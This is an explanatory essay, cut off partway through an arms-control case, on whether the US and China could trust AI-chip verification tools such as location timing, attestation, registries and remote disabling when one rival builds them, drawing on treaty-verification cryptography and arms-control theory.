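# Whether rival states would trust AI verification mechanisms that one country built alone

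## Chip checks, registries and attestation, and where each requires trust in its builder

Verification is how one state checks whether another is keeping an agreement. The United States and China have no agreement limiting artificial intelligence, but researchers have worked out in some detail how officials could check one. Most of their schemes start with AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large models. Few companies make these chips, and inspectors can count them. An agreement might cap how many chips a country runs, or require each one to stay in a declared data centre.

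*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a bilateral deal in which Washington and Beijing each want proof of the other's conduct. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most advanced chips and the security features inside them. A Chinese ministry that relies on a check inside an Nvidia chip is therefore relying on a company bound by American law, and an American agency would have the same problem with Huawei and Chinese law. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists "untrusted suppliers" among the severe security problems of any check that depends on the chip itself.

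Suppose a treaty caps the chips in one data centre in western China at 10,000, and a sealed counter built in California sends the daily total to Washington. China is the *host*, the state whose conduct is being checked and whose building holds the counter. The United States is the *verifier*, the state that relies on the total. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls these roles the Prover and the Verifier, and notes that some agreements put each state in both. The United States needs *authentication*, the assurance that the total came from the real counter and that nobody has altered it. China needs *host certification*, the assurance that the counter sends the total and does nothing else. China fears a *backdoor*, a hidden function that gives an outsider access, information or control, such as a microphone behind the panel or a command that cuts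 the power.

If Beijing relied on a counter built in California to monitor a data centre in Texas, the American host would have little to fear from the device. Beijing would have good reason to fear forged readings, because the builder may know how to make the counter send a false total. When the verifier's side builds the device, the host has to worry about backdoors instead.

### The four jobs behind the word "unilateral"

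A *unilateral mechanism* is one that a single state or its firms designed without the other party. It involves four jobs, which different people in different countries can do. The first is designing the device and writing its software. The second is manufacturing it, which includes loading the secret keys it will use. The third is running it, which means operating the servers, sending out software updates and keeping the records. The fourth is inspecting it, by reading the design, opening samples or visiting the sites where it works. An Nvidia chip, for example, can be designed in America, made in Taiwan and used in a building whose Chinese owner handles the daily operations.

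Most published designs for chip checks serve American export controls, the rules that keep advanced chips out of China, and they put almost all of the four jobs on the American side. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assigns the firmware (the low-level software built into a chip) and the timing servers to manufacturers such as Nvidia or AMD. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces the export rules, would request the checks, and the agency or auditors it accredits would carry out inspections. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would hand the servers to a third party to avoid conflicts of interest. The Bureau would certify that third party, however, so the operator would be separate from Nvidia but still under Washington's authority.

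This arrangement makes sense for exports, where the host is a company in Malaysia or Singapore that wants to buy chips and can accept conditions of sale. A treaty partner is a rival state with its own intelligence services, and it will ask about each job separately.

### Location verification

Satellite navigation looks like the obvious way to find a chip, and it works badly. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out that GPS signals may not reach reliably into data centres and that one group of researchers built a device to fake them for about $200. The report prefers to measure delay. A *landmark*, which is a server at a position the verifier knows, conducts a short exchange with the chip:

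1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, called the challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its circuits and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's certificate.

The signature ties the answer to one chip, since only the holder of the secret key can produce it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The random number stops a cheat from reusing an old answer. Timing the answer shows the maximum distance to the chip.

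Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond, which is two thirds of the speed of light in empty space. If the whole exchange takes T milliseconds, the signal spends at most T/2 on the way out, so the distance D in kilometres obeys

D ≤ 200 × T/2 = 100 × T.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. Time spent computing the signature or waiting in a router lengthens the round trip, which makes the bound looser but never wrong. To rule out that a chip registered in Seoul is really in Qingdao, about 600 kilometres away, a landmark in Seoul must receive the chip's answer in under 6 milliseconds. For the Polish city of Gdansk and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, about 100 kilometres apart, the limit is 1 millisecond.

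Radio and satellite links can carry signals faster than fibre, at close to 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the 10-millisecond answer could come from up to 1,500 kilometres away. Nobody can beat a bound based on the speed of light, but in informal trials with real network data, IAPS found that honest equipment close to a landmark would often answer too slowly to pass, perhaps more than half the time.

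Working designs therefore accept less certain evidence in return for a more precise location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical paper that builds on the IAPS report of the same title, proposes a design in which the landmarks time messages among themselves and fit a curve that converts ordinary internet delays into distances, with about 95 percent of the observations under it. Each landmark pings the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest result, several landmarks combine their estimates, and the system flags a chip only after a pattern of odd readings over hours or days. Studies cited in the paper achieved accuracies of around 100 kilometres in Europe and the United States.

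The curve is reliable only if traffic moves at ordinary speeds. A cheat can lease *dark fibre*, a private cable with no congestion and few detours, and appear closer than the curve would allow. IAPS estimates that a strand from Kaliningrad to Gdansk rents for between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, a trivial sum for a government. The strict 200-kilometre bound still holds, because light travels no faster in a private cable than in a public one. The designer therefore has to choose between a tight estimate that a rich opponent can distort and a loose one that it can distort very little.

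Even the strict bound only limits how far away a chip can be. A quick reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow reply does not show that it is far away. IAPS gives the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai as about 356 milliseconds, much the same as from Seoul to Bratislava, which is nine times further away. By the formula above, 356 milliseconds gives a maximum distance of 35,600 kilometres, which rules out no location on Earth because no two places are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applied timing to a rented cloud machine and tested 11 false locations around the world. The measurements excluded nine but could not rule out the other two. The check also covers only chips that are switched on and connected, and Avellar and Grunewald concede that it cannot catch diversion during shipping or storage. Nor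 does it show what a chip is computing.

Export enforcement can tolerate much of this, because it only needs to establish whether a chip has stayed out of China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Grunewald claiming only that officials can rule out that a chip is further away than its buyer says. Under a treaty, Washington would want to know that each declared chip is in its declared Chinese building, which requires landmarks nearby, inside China. IAPS warns that the Chinese military could reach landmarks there, and it cites an experiment in which control of a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 kilometres. The unsigned paper adds that the Great Firewall, China's filtering of its internet traffic, may cause long delays and unusual routes. China would likewise need landmarks near the data centres of Virginia,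 on American soil and American cables.

The method first requires trust in the designer, whose circuit must keep the key inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart call protecting that key the main security issue, because anyone who extracts it can answer from a different machine in the right place. The host has the chips for years and can take them apart. Tee and Happel consider extraction plausible enough to look for a substitute. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, they identify a chip by small physical differences in its hardware, and they reached up to 100 percent re-identification, though only in small-scale tests.

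Rival states would also have to trust the factory, or whoever loads the keys, because anyone who kept a copy of a chip's key at manufacture could imitate that chip indefinitely. They would have to trust the firmware updater and the operator of the landmark servers too. A Chinese host would be letting an American firm install code on its processors, and a Chinese verifier would either accept timings from American servers or try to place its own.

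Encryption makes the host's problem worse. In the unsigned paper's design, the chip connects to the landmark over an encrypted channel. This keeps out eavesdroppers, but it also prevents the host from confirming that the message sent to a foreign server contains only one signed number. Authentication does not require encryption, since a signature works just as well on a message everybody can read. The design follows ordinary internet practice, where the owner of the machine and the owner of the connection usually have the same interests.

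### Attestation

Location verification shows roughly where a chip is. Attestation is a signed statement by the chip about its identity and the software it is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes it as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, which a remote party can trace back to the manufacturer. The measurement is a short digital fingerprint that the hardware computes from the code, and it changes if even one instruction changes. If the parties to a treaty could agree on software that blocks forbidden training runs, or that keeps an accurate log of every run, attestation could show a distant government that this software and no other had started.

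Nvidia already sells chips with attestation because customers who rent chips in someone else's data centre want proof that the owner cannot read their data. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, explains how it works.

Before the chip leaves the supply chain, Nvidia permanently burns a unique secret, the Device Identity Key, into its hardware and issues a certificate for it. A certificate is a signed statement in which one key holder confirms that another key is genuine. Nvidia's certificates form a chain of five, from bottom to top: the chip's attestation certificate, its device certificate, a provisioning authority's certificate, a certificate for the chip model, and the company's root certificate, which is signed with its own key.

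When the chip starts, it combines its burnt-in secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a signing key, so different firmware yields a different key. A verifier follows the certificate chain up to Nvidia's root, fetches the chip's signed report, and then compares the fingerprints in the report with a reference file from Nvidia. Intel, whose attestation service works alongside Nvidia's, calls the reference values "golden measurements."

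Every step depends on the secret burnt into the chip and the circuit that uses it, which together are called the *root of trust*. Everything above them can be checked by arithmetic, but those checks prove nothing if the circuit is flawed or someone else knows the secret, even though the arithmetic still comes out right.

Nvidia does nearly all the jobs in attestation itself. In *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers its networking equipment, Nvidia describes itself as both the endorser of its devices and the supplier of the reference values. Its key tables list a root authority that the company stores and manages, an intermediate authority at its headquarters, and below that a provisioning authority for each manufacturing facility, which certifies the individual devices. Nvidia also has an online service, described in its *API Documentation*, that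 reports in real time whether a device's certificate is still valid.

Under Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, an organisation runs the checking software on its own premises and keeps local copies of the reference and certificate data, even on a network cut off from the internet. A foreign government could then check its chips without contacting an American server each time. It would still be comparing them against Nvidia's files, and it would need an agreement with Nvidia to get those files.

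A memory repair on some Nvidia processors shows how much attestation depends on those files. These processors can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by blowing a fuse, and then continue to work normally. The repair changes the physical measurements that attestation checks, so Nvidia had to warn customers that older drivers would reject these genuine chips. Nvidia explained that the failures were not security breaches, and a commercial customer has every reason to accept that. Under a treaty, if a rival's chip failed the check, only the chip's maker could tell the verifier whether the cause was a repair or a violation. Refusing updates also carries a risk, because a host that froze its drivers for fear of what a new version might contain could start failing inspections it should pass.

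A rival that relied on Nvidia's attestation would have to trust:

- the designer, to have built a circuit that measures the software actually loaded and that contains no hidden function;
- the factory and the provisioning authority, to have certified only real chips and kept no copies of their secrets;
- the holder of the root key, never to sign a false certificate, even if a government demanded one;
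- the firmware updater, whose next release becomes the new definition of a valid chip;
- the operator of the reference and status services, to answer honestly and to go on answering during a crisis.

How much each of these risks matters depends on which country is checking. When the United States verifies Nvidia chips in China, Washington trusts the holder of the root key, and its remaining worry is that Chinese engineers will extract a secret from a chip they possess. Beijing worries about the circuit and the updates. When China verifies Nvidia chips in the United States, the root key becomes the greatest danger, because an American agency with a false certificate could present a simulated chip as a real one and pass all of Beijing's checks.

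With Huawei's chips, the United States would be the side that had to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a research design for protected computing on Huawei's Ascend processors, has the vendor embed the root key during manufacture and sign the keys derived from it. At start-up, the chip rejects any firmware without the manufacturer's signature. This stops a thief from installing altered code, but it also stops a suspicious host from replacing the vendor's code with a version that the host has written or inspected.

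Technical measures can reduce some of this distrust. A government that holds the approved firmware can compute the fingerprint itself, and if it also has the source code, it can read what the firmware does. Neither check verifies the circuit. Baker and colleagues say that researchers have not yet solved the problem of scanning a finished chip to confirm that its layout matches the published design. They want open, heavily vetted designs for the security features before a treaty relies on them. They also describe monitoring devices outside the chip, such as taps on its network cables, which would reduce reliance on the chip's maker. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about protected computing as a way to run only code that both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's data, but they doubt that present chips would withstand a well-resourced state. Attestation is therefore most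 convincing against the dishonest cloud companies and hackers it was designed to stop, and much less convincing when the manufacturer's own government is a party to the dispute.

### Chip registries

Both checks apply to chips the verifier already knows exist. A registry lists those chips. IAPS describes an entry as containing a unique identifier such as a serial number, the company that bought the chip, the place or country where it runs, and other relevant details. Mobile phone networks use a similar system, in which each handset has an identity number and a network can refuse a handset whose number is on a list of stolen phones.

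A chip's registry entry begins at the factory or at the first sale. It must then be updated whenever the chip is resold, moved, repaired or scrapped, and usually only the owner knows when these things happen. Avellar and Grunewald describe how a chip can pass through a few large distributors and a scattered network of small resellers between Nvidia and the end user. The American government's existing records come from licence applications and export filings, so they show what exporters have shipped, not which chips are now in a given building. Only one class of licensed data centres has to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

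A registry is reliable evidence only if someone checks it against the actual chips. Inspectors can visit a site and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the registry. Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests, which don't require a site visit. The Bureau would choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office. A chip that has been moved to another country is unlikely to arrive in time.

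An inspector needs relatively few random requests to detect diverted chips. If an owner has diverted a fraction f of its registered chips, the probability that at least one of n random requests is for a missing chip is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 1 percent diverted, 300 requests give 1 − 0.99^300, or roughly 95 percent, and the figure hardly depends on whether the owner has 30,000 chips or 300,000. The burden would be small, since data centres already replace chips that fail. A study that the two researchers cite found a failure rate of about 0.45 percent a year in a fleet of 1,056.

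The calculation assumes that a returned chip is the chip on the list, but a cheat can peel off a serial number and put it on another device. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and the indictment describes dummy servers with real-looking labels meant to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming doubtful cases by attestation from a chip under power, which is much harder to fake than a label. Attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys, so the registry then depends on them too.

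Sampling has a larger gap, because it tests only the chips on the list and cannot reveal one that was never entered. Avellar and Grunewald recall that international nuclear inspectors, who concentrated on declared facilities, missed Iraq's secret weapons programme around 1990. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring the factories that make the chips and tracking each chip from there. For American designs, China would then depend on production figures from Nvidia and its suppliers unless it could station people at the plants. For Huawei's chips, the United States would depend on Chinese factories in the same way. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, say that inspecting semiconductor plants requires the host state's permission, and that tension between two countries may by itself decide whether either grants it.

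Of the three mechanisms, a registry puts the least foreign technology into the host's machines. It can be kept on paper, so the host has little reason to suspect a backdoor. But a complete registry would show a rival how much computing power the country owns and where it is, which would be useful to military planners. Arms control offers a partial solution in the information barrier, equipment that shows an inspector only an agreed yes or no. Rivals would also see the embassy procedure differently, because a chip returned from the other side's embassy has been out of its owner's sight and within reach of the other side's technicians.

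A chip registry mostly requires trust in people. The factory must record every chip, the owners must report changes, and the keeper of the database must not add, delete or backdate entries. A rival could guard against tampering with the database by holding its own dated copy. It has only inspection and intelligence to guard against a factory that leaves chips out.

### Reporting and disabling

A location reply or an attestation report gives the verifier information and leaves the chip running, but engineers can use the same signed exchange to stop the chip. IAPS calls this "region locking" and compares it to printer cartridges that don't work outside their sales region. A milder version would only slow the chip down until the owner gave an explanation.

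*5G CATS* (2026) describes a check that also controls whether a chip can compute. Equipment on a 5G mobile network sends the chip a challenge at an unpredictable moment and times the answer. If the answer passes, the equipment sends back a signed *lease* with an expiry time. The chip computes only while it holds a valid lease, and if the lease runs out, it halts until the next successful round. The researchers set the time limit so that 99.9 percent of honest round trips would meet it, and in their replay of recorded data no honest chip stood idle for more than one round.

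After a bad report, the verifier must raise its suspicion with the host, who can offer an explanation. With a lease, whoever holds the signing key decides from one period to the next whether the host's data centres work at all, and the host loses computing time to a false alarm before anybody has discussed it. False alarms could be common, judging from the strict light-speed bound that IAPS tried. The unsigned location paper would allow throttling only after the system had been thoroughly proven accurate. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any tool that both verifies and enforces, and suggest requiring several parties to approve an enforcement action.

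American lawmakers have also separated tracking from remote shutdown. The Chip Security Act, still a bill in December 2026 according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, would make chipmakers track and report on their chips. It would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes, although one of the bill's sponsors plans a stricter proposal with operating licences. China's internet regulator, by contrast, named location tracking and remote shutdown together when it summoned Nvidia in 2025, according to Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025).

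A chip that only reports today could gain a command to halt in a later firmware update, because it accepts firmware that its maker has signed. The host can test a chip in isolation and, if it gets the source code, read the current version, but neither check shows what the next update will contain. A promise that a mechanism only reports is therefore as reliable as the host's control over updates.

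For each mechanism, the table lists where a rival would need to trust someone else. The last column lists inspections that could replace some of that trust.

| Mechanism | Designer | Maker | Operator | What inspection could test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | The key cannot leave the chip, and the reply carries nothing extra | Nobody kept a copy of the key | Landmarks give true times, and updates add no hidden function | Landmark sites, firmware source code |
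| Attestation | The circuit measures what really loads | Only genuine chips receive certificates | The root key signs nothing false, and reference files are accurate | Firmware source code, scans of sample chips |
| Registry | Identifiers are hard to copy | Every chip enters the list | Owners report moves, and nobody rewrites old entries | Random samples, factory output |

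## What theory says two rivals need before both can rely on one instrument

China wants the counter in the Chinese data centre to be open to inspection, because a closed foreign box may hide a backdoor. But if Chinese engineers can reach the circuits whenever they like, they can also change the total, so the United States wants the counter sealed.

Disputes between rivals over verification predate AI. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes one between the Americans and the Soviets in early talks on nuclear disarmament. The Americans considered a promise to disarm empty without adequate control, while the Soviets considered it espionage to check military activity before anybody had disarmed. Cryptographers later worked on the part of the problem involving data, and political scientists studied when rivals can agree on monitoring at all.

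### Signatures that both sides can check

Gustavus Simmons worked on treaty monitoring at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. His paper *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* separates two things a receiver wants to know about a message: who sent it, and whether anyone has altered, repeated or delayed it since.

His smallest example authenticates a message without hiding it. A sender wants to transmit "buy" or "sell" over a line on which an opponent can listen and interfere. Beforehand, sender and receiver secretly toss a coin twice. The first toss decides whether "buy" must carry the tag Hi or Lo, and the second toss does the same for "sell". An opponent who hears "Buy-Hi" and wants to replace it with "sell" has to guess the tag, so he succeeds half the time. The two tosses have four possible outcomes, which gives four secret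 rules. With N such rules, the opponent's best chance of deceiving the receiver is at least

P = 1/√N.

The limit is one half for four rules and about four in a billion for a cipher with 56-bit keys, which has 2^56 rules.

The sender and receiver in this example trust each other, but a host and a verifier do not. Anyone who knows the secret rule can both check tags and write valid ones. If Washington held the counter's secret rule, it could forge a reading that showed China breaking the treaty, and a neutral judge could not tell it from a real one.

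A public-key signature, the kind that chips send in a location check, avoids this, because the key that checks it cannot write it. The counter keeps the private key inside its case, and both governments hold the public one. Every day:

1. The counter writes its message in plain text, for example "reading 412: 9,850 chips".
2. It computes a signature from that exact text and its private key, and attaches the signature.
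3. Chinese officials read the message, confirm that it contains only what the treaty allows, and forward it.
4. American officials use the public key to check that the signature fits the text.

If someone in China changes 10,150 to 9,850, the signature no longer matches. The host can therefore read all the data but can't change any of it unnoticed. The verifier can tell from the serial numbers if the host withholds a bad reading or sends an old one twice. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) builds the same precautions into a family of sensors. Each sensor signs its data at the source and numbers its messages, and its enclosure destroys the private key if it detects tampering. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* also describes a device called the Red Box, which lets the host review and black out parts of the data while the verifier stays confident that the rest is genuine.

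Public keys matter even more in a treaty with many members, because a secret key shared by all of them would let any member forge a reading. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommends public-key methods for the worldwide sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests.

If an instrument authenticates its readings with a single private key, whoever loaded the key could have kept a copy and could forge readings. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, solves this by combining two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Forging a reading would then require the cooperation of every party. No party has to keep any of the data secret from another, and an outside arbiter can also verify that a reading is authentic.

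Simmons called his signature scheme a complete technical solution to trustworthy verification, but he assumed that a sound data acquisition system already existed. The signatures prove that a number came from the counter and that nobody changed it on the way. They would prove the same about a counter that its builder had designed to skip every tenth rack of chips. They also cannot show the host that the case contains no second transmitter.

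Simmons also found that some digital signatures can carry hidden information, so the host and verifier would have to agree on the signature method as well as the text of the messages. Desmedt's *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* proposes a scheme intended to prevent such hidden information and discusses using it in treaty verification.

### Information barriers

Letting the host read every message works when the verifier may read it too, but sometimes the raw measurement is itself secret. An inspector can measure a container's radiation to confirm that it holds a nuclear warhead, but a detailed measurement would reveal the warhead's design. In a data centre, logs detailed enough to show that a training run stayed under a limit could also reveal to a rival how a company trains its models.

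An information barrier puts a computer between the detector and the inspector. The two sides agree on a question in advance, such as whether a run used less than a certain amount of computation. The computer compares the detector's measurement with the agreed value, lights a green or red lamp, then erases the data. Weapons laboratories have built such devices for inspecting warheads.

The barrier protects the host's secret but makes authentication harder, because the verifier can no longer check the lamp against the raw data. If the host built the box, a hidden switch could turn the lamp green for an empty container, while a box built by the verifier could have a hidden memory that stores the measurement for the verifier to collect later. A signature on the result solves neither problem, because a rigged box would sign its result too. Each side therefore has to trust the builder or examine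 the box itself. The verifier has to finish its examination before the box measures anything, because the host will not let a device that has measured the secret leave the building.

The parties would also have to fix the question's thresholds and say how often inspectors may ask it. A single yes or no reveals little, but a verifier who could choose a new threshold each time could pick out one chip count from 1,024 possibilities with ten answers. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on AI verification and arms control, wants engineers to test what a mechanism leaks under repeated questions and when an adversary combines the answers with other data. He wants mechanisms to have "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can check for itself what the other side collected, kept and passed on.

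A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces another party that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can do part of the barrier's job. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, suggest that a developer could use one to prove that an AI system meets an agreed safety standard. They add that such proofs still take too much computing for all but narrow uses. The proof also has to start from true data about what the chips did, and the verifier gets that data from hardware that somebody built.

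### Opening some units at random

If neither side trusts the builder, the suspicious side can take some of the instruments apart. Suppose an American firm delivers 100 counters that are meant to be identical. The firm has to finish all 100 before it learns which ones China will open. Chinese officials then choose 20 by a method the firm cannot predict, and their engineers dismantle them. American staff guard the other 80 until they go into service so that nobody can alter them.

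Suppose the firm has hidden a transmitter in 5 of the 100. The Chinese engineers miss all of them only if every altered counter is among the 80 they leave closed. The chance of that is 80/100 for the first altered counter, then 79/99 for the second, and so on:

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32.

The engineers therefore open at least one altered counter about 68 percent of the time. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − f)^n, assumes that each chip is returned before the next is drawn, and would give 64 percent. The exact figure is higher because each clean counter the engineers remove raises the share of altered ones among the rest.

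If the firm had altered five of the 100 counters, inspectors would have to open 45 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, which would leave 55 to use. If it had altered only one, opening 20 would catch it just 20 percent of the time, and one transmitter may be all a spy needs. The chance of being caught still matters to a firm that hopes to sell chips in many countries, so sampling can deter tampering even when it would probably miss it.

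The calculation also assumes that the engineers recognise an altered counter when they open it. If they notice the change only half the time, and each attempt is independent, the 68 percent drops to about 41 percent.

Sampling is much less effective when every unit has the same flaw. If the design contains a hidden function, all 20 opened counters contain it, and the engineers have no clean one to compare them with. Opening more units gives them more material to study, but a method that misses the flaw in the first counter will probably miss it in the twentieth.

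Dismantling randomly selected chips is best at catching a builder who tampers with a few units in a batch. A hidden function in an Nvidia design would be harder to catch, because it would be in every copy the factory made. Dismantling chips also would not reveal a copied key or a later firmware update.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Even an instrument that works exactly as agreed can make a treaty impossible. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors also learn things that would help in a war. States therefore keep spending heavily on weapons when an agreement to limit them would leave both sides better off. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can always remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

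In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other watches it. If the watcher catches the first state cheating, it ends the deal and responds by arming or attacking. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, the deal deters cheating when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects the work in that period. The bracket is the total chance that cheating comes to light, either because the weapon appears or because the monitors catch the attempt. S is the value that both sides save by having the deal, which is the most the cheat can lose. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if caught, and k is the cost of trying.

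Suppose S = 10, G = 100, λ = 0.1 and k = 2. The right side is 8, so the chance of exposure must be at least 0.8, and τ must be at least 78 percent. If the weapon were worth only 60, the required τ would drop to 33 percent. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a country that agrees to keep a hundred nuclear weapons, which needs less watching than a country that agrees to have none because a few extra bombs change less. In an AI treaty, G would depend on how long a lead in AI would last, which nobody knows.

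Deterrence sets a floor under τ, which the model calls the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a ceiling. As monitoring becomes more intrusive, the watching state learns more about the other's bases, stocks and weak points, and at some level it would gain more from using that knowledge in a war or an arms race than from keeping the agreement. When spies and satellites cannot reach the floor alone, the two states can agree on inspections only if

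floor ≤ ceiling.

If the other state's secrets are far from what the inspectors need to see, some range of monitoring is acceptable to both sides. If the secrets are in the same building, the least monitoring one side needs may be more than the other will accept. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both states can arm.

The historical evidence includes Iraq, where the office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him personally. An inspection thorough enough to clear Iraq would therefore have exposed his security arrangements to the United States, which was trying to overthrow him. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, and many American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons.

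Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. These cases show that leaders worried about the trade-off between verifying a deal and exposing their own weaknesses, and sometimes refused inspections because of it. The failed negotiations might have failed anyway, since other disputes divided the same governments, and earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics.

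An instrument built by one rival can undermine either requirement, depending on which side built it. Suppose the verifying state built it, as with an American counter in China. A counter that works as claimed sends Washington one number. If it might also map the building's network or cut its power, the same amount of monitoring would give Washington a larger advantage in a war, which lowers the ceiling on how much monitoring China can accept. The model assumes that both states know how much monitoring would help an attacker, but with a foreign instrument only the builder knows. Beijing could therefore refuse a counter that works exactly as claimed, because it could not rule out hidden functions.

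When the host's side built the instrument, τ may fall below the floor. Suppose Beijing relies on Nvidia's attestation to check data centres in Texas. In tests, the chips might report violations 99 percent of the time. But if American officials can make them report falsely, the τ that matters to Beijing is the probability that the chips report violations Washington wants to hide, which could be close to zero.

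### Monitoring technology that also serves spying

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder, because a sensor that catches more cheating may also collect more secrets. A tool that works only with the host's consent has to offer what she calls demonstrable control. The two sides must be able to limit what it collects, and the host must be able to see that the limit holds.

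She compares an inspector with a fixed camera. The host can decide where the inspector goes and how long he stays, and can confiscate his notes, but it cannot stop him turning his head or find out what he remembers. With a camera, the two sides can agree in advance which way it points and how much detail it records.

To convince Beijing that a sensor cannot see more than it should, Washington might have to explain how the sensor works and so give away its own technology. Vaynman therefore sees an advantage in well-known or even outdated equipment, because each side already understands what it can do. An advanced AI chip is nearly the opposite, since its maker guards the circuit design as a trade secret and Washington restricts its export. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want to publish the entire design of the monitoring hardware so that every party can check it, but the parties would still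 have to confirm that a finished chip matches the design.

Vaynman argues that using AI to analyse the readings makes matters worse, because states keep their algorithms secret and nobody can be sure what an algorithm will find in the data. Daley applies the point to a deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Reports on chip use could reveal how fast a country can gather computing power and where its bottlenecks are, and a rival could store the reports and reanalyse them years later with better tools.

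He expects this fear to reinforce itself. The host restricts its data, the verifier becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the request makes the host more suspicious. His argument rests on reasoning and analogy, since no such deal exists. It also assumes that both countries want to warn each other. If one believes it can win a lasting lead, it has little reason to join, however good the instruments are.

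### Whether a deal only has to be better than none

States sign agreements without trusting each other, so perhaps they don't need to trust the verification instruments either. On this view, a government only has to prefer a treaty that relies on an instrument it doubts to no treaty.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring does not have to be perfect, because a state that gains from the deal will comply even if it has some chance of getting away with cheating. They read the nuclear agreement with Iran this way. It gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to military bases, where access might have helped an attacker choose targets.

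How much doubt to tolerate is also a political choice. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. SIPRI concludes that no general answer exists to how much verification is enough, and that governments have to negotiate the level for each agreement. According to the description of a book by Vaynman, states that expect deception sometimes take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive verification, for instance when the other side has a new leader. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. States could therefore begin with a partial arrangement and improve it.

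The objection is right about ordinary faults. In the example above where the weapon was worth 60, a counter that missed violations at random 40 percent of the time would still deter cheating. But a builder can design an instrument to fail when it suits him. The verifier loses little if it doubts the counter and ignores it, but if it slows its own AI programme because the counter shows compliance, it could end up worse off than without the treaty.

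How much new risk the host takes on depends on what it already uses. A new foreign counter would expose China to a risk it would not otherwise run, and whatever Washington learned from it would remain useful after the treaty collapsed. But if a data centre already runs Nvidia chips, any backdoor in them would be there with or without a treaty. Vaynman makes a similar point about satellites, which photograph the same bases whether or not an agreement mentions them. The treaty would add risk through any further requirements, such as new circuits, compulsory firmware updates or a connection to foreign servers. A duty to keep using the chips would also add risk, because China could no longer replace them with its own.

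## Arms control cases in which one side's instruments monitored the other

At the end of the Cold War, American and Soviet officials repeatedly had to decide whether to let the other side's instruments into their missile plants, weapons test sites and airspace. The equipment measured weapons rather than computing, and China, which was not a party to any of the treaties involved, might weigh the same risks differently.

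### An X-ray scanner at a Soviet missile plant

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 300 to 3,400 miles. The Soviet Union went on assembling the longer-range SS-25, which the treaty allowed, at a factory in the closed city of Votkinsk. The SS-25 left by rail in a canister much like that of the banned SS-20. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the American inspection agency's official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains how inspectors could tell the two missiles apart. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so inspectors had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

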